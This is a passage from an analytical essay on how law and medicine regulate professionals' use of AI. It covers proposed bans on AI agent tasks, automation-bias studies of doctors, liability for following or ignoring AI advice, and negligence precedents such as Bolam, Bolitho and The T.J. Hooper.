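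A ban on agents taking depositions is easy to understand and follow, but it invites creative compliance. A lawyer could sit in the room and read out questions that an agent supplies after each answer. The ban on negotiating claims is probably too broad in places. If a client authorises a settlement of between $450 and $600 over a scratched car, an agent confined to that range could do little harm, and paying a lawyer to haggle would cost more than the $150 at stake. The ban may also be too narrow, because the word "claims" may not cover a lease or a business contract, where an agent's careless promise could cost far more. The last part of the proposal fills such gaps by covering "activities that call for an attorney's own judgment", but that is a standard rather than a specific rule, and lawyers disagree about which activities qualify.

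New South Wales tried bans earlier, in November 2024, when Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 for the state's Supreme Court. The note prohibited the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements. Experts needed the court's permission before using it to draft their reports. Lawyers could use AI for written submissions, but they had to verify the citations and could not rely solely on an AI tool to do so. California's phrase "personally verified" leaves open whether lawyers can rely solely on an AI tool for this.

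The first version also barred lawyers from entering some restricted material, such as documents obtained by subpoena, into any generative AI program. In late January 2025, days before the note took effect, Bell relaxed the ban to allow this if the material stayed in a controlled and confidential system, was used only for the case at hand, and was not used to train a model. When the same court writes and amends the rules, it can correct a rule that covers too much within weeks.

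The ban on AI-written affidavits will still make sense when models improve, because an affidavit is supposed to contain what a witness remembers, and an AI's polished wording can make it weaker evidence. The requirement to verify citations by means other than AI assumes that AI checkers are unreliable, which may stop being true. Florida's proposed limits are harder to classify. If agents are barred from taking depositions because they miss evasive answers, the ban will need review once they improve, but it could last much longer if the reason is that clients are entitled to have a licensed person conduct the questioning. Stating the reason in the opinion would help a later committee decide whether to keep the ban.

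### Which requirements will go out of date?

California's current comment period will close nearly seventeen months after the court's letter. At the pace Mills cited for software work, the length of the tasks that agents can complete would grow almost fiftyfold in that time. Agents may not improve at the same pace in legal work, but a comment that described the agents of August 2025 in any detail would probably already need rewriting.

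The task force that drafted California's rule on the courts' own use of AI wanted to balance uniformity with flexibility because the tools were changing so rapidly. It therefore set out broad legal and ethical principles and did not prescribe how courts could use the tools, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use* (2025).

Definitions are an obvious weak point. Senate Bill 574 applies to systems that can generate "synthetic content" resembling their training data. That includes an agent built on a language model, but it describes what the agent writes, not what it does. The State Bar's guidance extends "generative artificial intelligence" to any present or future computational system that generates "outputs, recommendations, or actions". Including actions covers agents much better, but read literally, the definition also covers a pocket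 calculator. Such breadth does little harm in advisory guidance that asks for care in proportion to the risk, but it would be absurd in a statute with a disclosure requirement.

The legislature required the state's Judicial Council to publicly revisit Standard 10.80, the standard for judges, and revise it as necessary to reflect the development of generative AI. In July, legislators had agreed to require this every two years, but the enacted text sets no interval. Nobody has to revisit the statute's provisions on lawyers, which only the legislature can amend. Those provisions seem to need review more, because they contain fixed requirements that are more likely to become outdated than the judges' standard, which consists largely of "reasonable steps".

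Some specific requirements should last because they don't depend on how capable AI is. The New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to bill clients for time that AI saved them or time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. If an agent reduces a ten-hour job to one hour, a lawyer who charges by the hour can bill for one hour, and if next year's agent reduces it to six minutes, the lawyer can bill for six minutes. Similarly, California's guidance treats a general AI subscription as overhead and lets lawyers pass on specific charges for a client's case only at cost, unless the client agrees in writing to a markup.

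The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, run to 96 pages. The committee organised them mainly by existing duties such as competence, diligence, communication and fees, with a separate guideline on using AI to record and summarise conversations. This makes them easier to update, because the committee can replace its advice on recording without revisiting what competence means. But 96 pages is a lot for a sole practitioner to read, and New York's short court rule on AI may suit them better.

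Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a committee of the New York City Bar Association wants a national framework in the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Lawyers who work in several states would benefit from having one text to learn. However, an amendment about agents would have to go through the association and then each state, and California alone has spent more than a year on a few comments. Anything in the Model Rules would therefore have to be general enough to stay useful for years. Limits on particular agent tasks would fit better in state guidance or court rules that a single body can revise.

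## Does holding the doctor responsible settle how AI may be used?

Medical regulators rely on a general duty that makes the doctor responsible for the decision, whatever tool contributed to it. They have mostly avoided lists of tasks that AI may never do, such as the one proposed for Florida's lawyers.

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), holds doctors "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI and answerable for any harm, because boards regulate doctors and not their tools. The FSMB expected rules about specific uses to fail because rule-making can't keep up with the technology, much as Rathi later argued for finance. The General Medical Council (GMC), which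 registers and disciplines doctors in the UK, takes a similar view in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. It adds that whoever created, tested or updated a tool remains responsible for their part.

Holding the doctor responsible settles who answers to the regulator. A doctor can't blame the software, and a patient who wants to complain doesn't have to find out which company wrote it.

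But the duty doesn't determine what the doctor should decide. Suppose an AI tool finds no blood clot on a scan, but the patient's symptoms worry the doctor. Should the doctor accept the result, order another test, or treat the patient anyway? The GMC says it can't tell doctors what to do in individual situations. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, found little guidance on how far professionals should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation (*How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*, 2026). A national commission on AI in healthcare also concluded in September 2026 that professionals need clarity about their responsibilities (reported in Bone, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*, 2026).

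The FSMB goes somewhat further than the GMC. It says a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and that following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who doesn't follow it should write down the reason, which should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care. Read literally, this makes it harder to disagree with the AI than to agree. Many conditions have two acceptable treatments, and a doctor who prefers the one the AI didn't suggest can't honestly call the other substandard.

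The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) can also make it easier to accept an AI recommendation than to reject it. It says doctors should record their reasoning if they use AI outside usual practice, or if they reject a recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient. A doctor who follows the AI in the usual way has less to write, which is tempting at the end of a long clinic. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, avoids this problem by advising staff to document their reasons whether they follow or override AI.

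Decided cases have so far added very little guidance on how doctors may use AI. According to Patient Safety Learning, the GMC received six AI-related complaints about five doctors in the first half of 2026, and only two of the previous year's complaints led to an investigation. NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for work done with AI.

### Do responsible doctors catch the errors?

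Making doctors responsible protects patients only if doctors can tell when the tool is wrong. Experiments suggest that they often can't.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time and the most experienced 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

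A real product would presumably make fewer mistakes, so a human check would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. Suppose a tool is wrong on 20 mammograms in 1,000, and the most experienced radiologists respond as they did in the study. They would correct about 9 of the 20 errors but also give the wrong rating to about 173 of the 980 mammograms that the tool got right. This exaggerates the problem, because radiologists would probably defer more to a tool they knew was so accurate, and neighbouring ratings don't always lead to different treatment.

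Other studies found the same weakness. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made decisions less accurate than unaided ones, while correct advice raised the likelihood of an accurate decision by a factor of ten. (This presumably means the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.) Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when the advice was harder to verify. Showing the AI's reasons didn't reliably help and sometimes made people trust a wrong answer more.

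Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, and no patient was at risk, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual.

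A further difficulty is that doctors may gain little from an AI system that diagnoses better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors spent an hour on up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors. The doctors with access apparently gained so little because they didn't use the model well or didn't believe its answers.

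That model was GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that by 2026, studies often found that language models diagnosed as well as doctors and sometimes better. Doctors also seem to benefit more when the tool fits into the way they work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, tested a system that makes suggestions while the doctor is talking to the patient. It cites earlier work suggesting that doctors gain more when they have training in AI or work with it in a structured way, but its own results showed a sign of over-reliance.

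Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. If doctors had simply adopted what the chatbot told them, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it, but a program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. The trial found no sign of copying, but it included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have noticed one.

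Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. In the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference may be chance, but the AI group did no worse with 44% fewer readings. The radiologists owed the same duty in both groups, so a general duty on the individual doctor doesn't determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

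Doctors who use AI for a long time may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel, but used it in only some procedures. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

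If AI caused that fall, the doctors became worse at colonoscopy without AI within a few months. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. A randomised study would be worth its cost, because hospitals need to know whether to make doctors practise without AI.

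Doctors seem less worried. In *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, the GMC reports interviews in which doctors recognised the risks but felt confident about managing them. That confidence may not be a reliable guide, since many of the radiologists in the mammogram study would probably have said the same beforehand.

### Four specific interventions

Some American states have regulated particular uses of AI in more detail. California has one law about messages to patients and another about insurance, and Illinois restricts AI therapy, while Utah has relaxed its rules to let AI renew prescriptions.

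| Measure | Harm it addresses | What it allows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Assembly Bill 3030 | Patients take an unreviewed AI message for a clinician's | AI messages about a patient's health, with a notice and a way to reach a person | In force since January 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 1120 | Software refuses care that a patient needs | AI may assist the review, but only a qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on medical grounds | In force since January 2025 |
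| Illinois's therapy law | An unlicensed program acts as a therapist | Administrative help, and treatment plans that a licensed therapist reviews and approves | In force since August 2025 |
| Utah's pilots | Patients go without medicine while they wait for a renewal | Renewals by AI without a doctor | Four companies taking part |

California's law on messages exempts from its notice requirement any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. This is reasonable if the provider actually checks the message. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues reported in 2025, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Under the law, none of those messages would have needed a notice. The FSMB goes further and wants doctors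 to tell patients when and how they use AI. Under New Zealand's guidance, a simple statement is enough for low-risk AI, but high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions needs an explicit one. The guidance also bars doctors from using AI to impersonate themselves.

The insurance law specifies who must make the decision but not how long the clinician must spend on it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A process like that might satisfy a rule that requires only a doctor's signature. California's law also requires the decision to take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. But this requirement is a standard, and a regulator could enforce it only by examining individual decisions. The law also doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves,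 which federal law governs.

Illinois went furthest, barring therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself, and barring companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The rule clearly covers products sold as AI therapists, but a distressed person can still type the same things into an ordinary chatbot not marketed as therapy. The rule may also forbid something useful. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, symptoms fell by about half on average among people with depression who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about unmonitored chatbots. But the Illinois ban seems to rule out even a chatbot that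 a therapist monitors.

Utah's approach is a harder test of the general duty, because no doctor makes the decision. The first company, Doctronic, began in January 2026 with about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Since a state can't waive federal law, the pilots depend on the FDA not intervening.

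By July, Utah's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The pilot has continued, and others have joined it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI in October, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

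Under the original plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the program acted alone. That review would catch frequent mistakes but would probably miss rare, serious ones. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, the doctors would have about a 61% chance of seeing none in 250. A renewal also gives a doctor a chance to notice something the patient hasn't mentioned, such as weight loss or a tremor. A count of wrongly renewed prescriptions would leave out many of the chances missed when the program acts alone.

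The FSMB seems to have recognised that its 2024 position doesn't cover this case. It announced in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) that a new group will draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. Boards can discipline a doctor who relies on a bad recommendation, but they can't discipline a program, because it holds no licence.

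### Blamed for following, blamed for overriding

A doctor who is held responsible for decisions made with AI, but has no guidance on when to follow its advice, can be blamed for either choice. A patient's lawyer will ask why nobody applied human judgment if the doctor follows wrong advice, or why the warning was ignored if the doctor overrides correct advice.

In a 2025 experiment on how people assign this blame, Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had flagged it. The participants read a short description on their own, without hearing experts or deliberating as a real jury would. Still, the radiologist made the same mistake each time, and the verdicts depended a good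 deal on whether the AI had flagged the bleed.

Suppose that in one year an AI tool flags 1,000 spots on lung scans that a radiologist believes are harmless, and the radiologist is right about 995 of them. Follow-up scans at £300 each would cost £300,000. If finding each of the five cancers early is worth £40,000, the benefit is £200,000, so trusting the radiologist would be better on average. But patients rarely sue over a follow-up scan that finds nothing, while a missed cancer with a recorded AI warning looks terrible in court. The radiologist will therefore probably order all 1,000 scans. Calfee and Craswell predicted this kind of excessive caution when a small deviation from the legal standard can be very costly.

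Another defensive response is to avoid AI altogether, because an unused tool leaves no warning in the record. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) lists liability concerns among the reasons even highly effective medical AI meets resistance. Avoiding AI may not stay safe for long, however. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises a statement by British legal experts that a radiologist could be negligent for *not* using a system that is good at finding tumours. How courts would decide such a case depends on how the standard of care changes.

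Keeping records gives careful doctors some protection. Clyde & Co recommends that doctors who consult a chatbot document why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. This is good advice for a difficult diagnosis. But a doctor who consults a tool 40 times a day and writes notes for two minutes each time would spend 80 minutes on them, and would soon start pasting in a standard sentence.

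### Should hospitals and developers share the duty?

The usual reply to the bind is that whoever can control the risk should be responsible for it. A doctor can notice that a recommendation doesn't fit the patient, but can't tell from one patient that an update made the tool worse at reading scans of older women. A hospital could discover this by checking a sample of results, and the developer could do so before releasing the update.

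In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, argued for changing the law along these lines. It has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but the national commission, whose members came from several fields, shared part of its concern. Medical Protection noted with approval that the commission recognised clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong.

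In Britain, hospitals already pay much of the cost of claims. As Clyde & Co explains, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. NHS Resolution expects claims to be far more likely against the NHS body than against the developer, and its schemes cover staff even if they used AI in ways their employer hadn't approved. An NHS doctor who trusts a faulty tool therefore has less to fear from a damages claim than from a complaint to the General Medical Council, which the hospital can't answer on the doctor's behalf.

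Developers are harder to hold liable because British product liability law covers defective products, and software that isn't part of a physical object may not count as a product. A chatbot that a doctor consults might therefore fall outside the law, even though a scanner with built-in AI might be covered. If the doctor reasonably relied on a chatbot that turned out to be wrong, the patient may have no claim against the doctor for negligence or against the developer for a defective product. Hospitals can write contracts that make the developer reimburse them, but a small clinic has little chance of getting such terms from a large supplier.

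Sharing the duty also has a drawback, since a rule that names one responsible person is at least easy for a patient to use. In *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, a co-author of a report in the medical journal JAMA told Health Tech World that the parties may blame each other, and that contracts may already have moved the liability elsewhere. Another co-author, Michelle Mello, thought courts could resolve these questions but that early inconsistency would raise costs for everyone. Patient Safety Learning reports that some respondents to the commission's call for evidence wanted the healthcare provider to be liable and some the manufacturer, while many favoured sharing liability according to each party's role.

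One way to keep that advantage is to let the patient claim against the hospital alone and leave the hospital and the developer to split the compensation between them. The doctor's duty could then cover only what a doctor can see and do, such as noticing that a recommendation conflicts with the patient's symptoms. The hospital would be responsible for choosing the tool, testing it on its own patients, and giving staff enough time to check its recommendations.

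Regulators can also put duties on developers before anyone is hurt. An independent commission led by NHS doctors recommended that new models start under close supervision and tight limits, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorisation as they prove themselves, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also recommended continuous monitoring in real use and stronger enforcement powers for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). None of them specifically updates product liability law, which disappointed Medical Protection. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is separately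 considering whether software should count as a product.

American doctors have less help of this kind. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that many AI tools fall outside the FDA's oversight, including some that support clinical decisions. The FSMB nevertheless expects doctors to understand a tool's design and training data well enough to judge its reliability. Few doctors could do that for a commercial language model, because the companies that make the leading models disclose little about their training data.

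## What do general duties require once AI outperforms the professional?

A doctor who can't assess a tool's training data can still find out how other doctors use it. Courts also rely on common practice. Few judges know how to read a scan or audit a bank, so they decide what "reasonable care" means by asking experts what competent members of the profession normally do. This works well when a practice is old enough for people to have agreed on it, but badly for a new AI system. People have had little time to learn how the system fails, and its supplier may replace it before the experts agree.

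### Three cases about accepted practice

In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electro-convulsive therapy, which doctors had given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Medical opinion at the time was divided over both precautions, and the hospital won. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that a doctor is not negligent under *Bolam* if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. English courts apply the same test to other professions, so two lawyers can do opposite things without either being negligent.

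*Bolitho* (1997) set a limit on this deference. Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital after his breathing failed, and the doctors had not put in a breathing tube. The claim failed because experts gave a defensible reason for not using one. But the House of Lords held that a judge may reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis, and that experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. Berz cites a 1999 case in which a doctor had not referred a patient for available tests. The court found the decision logically indefensible even though the chance of serious harm was small.

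An American court had gone further in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast. The radios on the two tugs belonged to their masters and did not work. The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios, and in fact only one did. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

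That sentence went further than the case required. Hand found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. The facts also made an unusually strong case for liability. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, they warned of dangers that a crew could learn about "in no other way", and one master admitted he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. Under *Bolam*, the owner might have won by calling a few respectable tug operators who also relied on their crews.

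### Can it be careless not to use AI?

In July 2026, a group of senior English lawyers called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. It doesn't bind the courts, which have so far decided little on the subject, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concluded that existing law can deal with most such harm, and that a professional can be negligent by using AI badly or by not using it.

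Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the view that a professional who didn't use AI should be compared with a careful colleague of similar seniority and expertise. A court would look at the profession's guidance and hear experts on what competent colleagues do. Whether the professional was negligent would therefore depend on accepted practice, and there may be none for a new tool.

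Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the three examples that Lavy and colleagues gave, which are not equally convincing. One is a solicitor who doesn't suggest AI to a client with a huge number of documents to review. Practice in this area is largely settled. In PLC Magazine's *Using AI disclosure roundtable discussion* (2026), lawyers note that the rules of the English business courts already require parties to consider such software above 50,000 documents, and one of them sees it used routinely above 20,000.

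Another is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions. This case is the closest to the tugs, because no human could read all the transactions. If 50 of a million payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has only about a 1.5% chance of including one. Auditors also pick out payments that look odd, so their real chances are better. But an auditor who relied only on a sample would need a good answer to the question in *Bolitho*, even if every other firm did the same.

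The third is a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours. Unlike the tugs' crews, a radiologist can also detect the danger without the equipment, by looking at the scan. The court would therefore have to decide whether the system would have done better than this particular radiologist. Berz points out that a system can be better than the average doctor but worse than the one being sued, and that suppliers rarely publish figures that would show whether this was so.

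Berz would recognise a duty to use a medical AI system only if a regulator had approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it, and doctors had enough information about its data and limits. A doctor who declined to use it would then have to give a reason, such as that the patient was outside the range the system was designed for. "Mere unease" would not be enough. Doctors would know their duty much more clearly from these conditions than from an expert's testimony years later. But if endorsement were slow, the conditions would also protect doctors who ignored a plainly better tool, and Hand refused to excuse that kind of lag.

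Berz also thinks doctors should be required to follow a recommendation only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. This condition is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing all the details of the trials, and rely on the drugs having passed them. If a system had passed equally demanding tests on patients like the one being treated, an explanation would add little. Showing doctors the AI's reasons has also not reliably helped them spot its mistakes. Berz replies that AI approval currently gives much weaker assurance than drug approval. That is a good argument for better tests, but it would no longer support the condition once those tests existed.

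A patient who proved carelessness would still have to prove that the system would probably have found the tumour in time. If the only evidence is that the system finds 40% of the tumours that radiologists miss, every such patient loses, including the 40% whose tumours it would have found. If the figure is 60%, every patient wins. Running the same version of the system on the patient's stored scan would provide much better evidence. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the drafters expect experts to fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment. But the supplier may have retired that version, and then nobody can run the test.

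Lavy and colleagues wrote about compensation, but people soon asked whether regulators should discipline lawyers for not using AI. A Law Gazette writer responded to their passage on failing to use AI, objecting that AI harms health and that relying on American technology could leave the justice system helpless if someone switched it off. CLEAR, an association of regulators, summarized an opinion piece on the subject in *Lawyers*, which describes lawyers as caught between pressure to adopt AI and their duties of competence and confidentiality.

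Disciplining lawyers for not using AI seems premature except where practice is already settled, as with very large document reviews. A court can at least point to a client who lost money, whereas a disciplinary panel might have only its own view of how a modern lawyer should work. Regulators have so far worried about misuse instead. The Solicitors Regulation Authority issued a warning in August 2026 after 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). A cautious solicitor who reads that warning will probably conclude that using AI is riskier than not using it.

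### Four duties and three kinds of system

The doubt about what a duty requires varies with the duty and with what the AI does. The table compares an assistant that writes drafts, a system more accurate than the professional, and an agent that acts without waiting for approval.

| Duty | Assistant that drafts | More accurate system | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Clear: judge the draft yourself | Doubtful: when to overrule the system | Doubtful: whether to accept work that only the agent can do |
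| Candour | Mostly clear: don't mislead anyone about the work | Doubtful: whether to mention a disagreement or a better tool | Doubtful: who is responsible for false statements nobody at the firm knew about |
| Confidentiality | Clear: use only secure systems | Mostly clear, unless the best system is less secure | Doubtful: how much the agent may see and remember |
| Supervision | Clear: read the work before it leaves the office | Doubtful: how to check work you could not do as well | Doubtful: which steps need approval |

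Conley (2025), in *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI*, found that guidance from American bar associations shares the principle that attorneys must know enough about a tool's risks and benefits to decide that using it for a particular task is in the client's interest. If the tool is a drafting assistant, they can then check its output against their own knowledge of the law.

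Professionals' own knowledge is a poor test of a system that outperforms them. Suppose a doctor misreads 6% of scans and a system misreads 2%, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that each scan either shows the disease or doesn't. They would disagree about 78 scans in 1,000, and the system would be right about 59 of those. A competent doctor therefore can't always trust their own reading. But always deferring would waste the doctor's skill in recognising the other 19, where the system is wrong, perhaps because the patient has had an operation that the developer never tested the system on. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which doctors and AI together did better than either alone, because they made different mistakes.

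An AI agent could also let a solicitor take on work in an unfamiliar field, such as foreign tax. Lawyers have long been able to do this by bringing in a specialist. It is unclear whether an agent counts as one, because unlike a human specialist, it has no licence and cannot be sued.

**Candour.** Mandagere reports that a lawyer who uses AI to analyse a client's prospects of success without telling the client is probably in breach of duty, and that telling the client does not excuse careless work. It is less clear what a lawyer must say after disagreeing with a system that is usually right, though the client would surely want to know about the disagreement. A patient would surely also want to know if a doctor doesn't use the better system, and English law already requires doctors to tell patients about alternative treatments. Berz thinks doctors must also tell patients if a system is known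 to work less well for people like them. On this view, doctors need not tell patients that nobody has tested the system on their group, which gives developers a reason not to test it.

The duty of candour often depends on what the professional knows, which is a problem when an AI agent communicates for them. If a lawyer's agent wrongly tells a buyer that a house has never flooded, and the lawyer has not read the message, the lawyer has not knowingly lied. Lavy and colleagues think a business will generally be liable if it presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, but no English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf. A simple rule that every agent's message counts as the professional's own would remove this doubt.

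AI changes the duty of confidentiality least, because a system's accuracy has no bearing on whether it keeps information secret. Legal Futures reports the drafters' view that a solicitor who puts privileged information into an insecure system is "highly likely" to be in breach. English judges have guidance to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world, according to Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*. Geoffrey Vos is England's most senior civil judge and chairs the taskforce.

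The duty of confidentiality becomes harder to apply when an outside company runs the most accurate system on less secure terms. The duty of competence is then a reason to share the client's file, despite the risk to confidentiality. The client can usually settle this conflict by choosing whether to allow it. AI agents pose a different problem, because an agent that works for two competing companies might use what it learned from the first to negotiate for the second, without ever sending anyone a document.

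A partner can meet the duty to supervise an AI drafting assistant much as they would with a trainee, by reading the draft. When the system is better than the partner, however, the partner will find few of its mistakes by reading its answers one at a time. Testing the system on cases with known answers and tracking its error rate makes more sense, but only an organisation with many cases can do that. A sole practitioner's duty to supervise may therefore amount to choosing a supplier that tests properly.

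With agents, it also matters who, if anyone, has to pay for a mistake. If a trainee carelessly sends a lender a false valuation, the firm is liable even if the partners did nothing wrong. But Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be liable in this way for an AI, because it isn't a legal person. If an agent sends the valuation, the lender may have to show that somebody at the firm was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent, or that the firm had accepted responsibility for the valuation. So a firm that replaces trainees with agents could owe outsiders less than before.

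Mandagere reports that the drafters narrow this gap by comparing an AI with a child. A careless adult is usually still liable when a child's own choice is the last step in causing the harm. The comparison fits an erratic agent better than one that outperforms its owner. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That may help the lender, but the partner still doesn't know how closely to watch the AI.

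### Empty reviews and shrinking duties

A legislature could avoid much of this doubt by requiring a professional to review and approve everything an AI system produces. In the scan example, this rule would make care worse if doctors always followed their own reading, because errors would rise from 20 per 1,000 scans to 60. If doctors approved whatever the system said, as trials suggest many would, errors would stay at 20 and the review would only add cost. The rule helps only if doctors are usually right when they overrule the system.

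In a lecture, Vos said the first rule of using AI in the legal process is that nobody should use its work without human checking. Vos later predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 decisions from a machine will inevitably approve them because of the pressure of time and money. Both statements are reasonable, and together they imply that a rule requiring review will become a formality soonest where the volume of work is greatest.

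A general duty can also fail less noticeably. Suppose property solicitors gradually stop reading the leases that their AI summarises, because the summaries seem good and no client has complained. After two years, an expert could truthfully tell a court that a responsible body of solicitors relies on the summaries alone. Under *Bolam*, the profession would have lowered its own standard by doing what was convenient. A judge could reject the practice as illogical under *Bolitho*, but would want to know how often the summaries omit something important, which nobody would have found out because solicitors had stopped reading the leases.

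Judges sometimes reject expert opinion. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* describes a case about a missed hip condition in which the court rejected an expert's suggestion that a radiologist need not review the whole image. Part of the expert's evidence also conflicted with published professional guidance and with what the radiologists said. Few professions have comparable guidance on AI yet. O'Reilly's *AI liability in healthcare* (2026) reports that Ian Jeffrey, the Law Society's chief executive, called for clearer guidance on how professional standards should adapt.

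### Can the courts keep up?

The usual reply is that general duties adapt through decided cases. English law "has frequently accommodated novel and disruptive technical developments", Lavy and colleagues wrote in a passage quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). This is true, but it can take years. The barges sank in March 1928, and Hand gave judgment 52 months later, in July 1932. Patrick Bolitho was in hospital in January 1984, and the House of Lords decided the case 166 months later, in November 1997.

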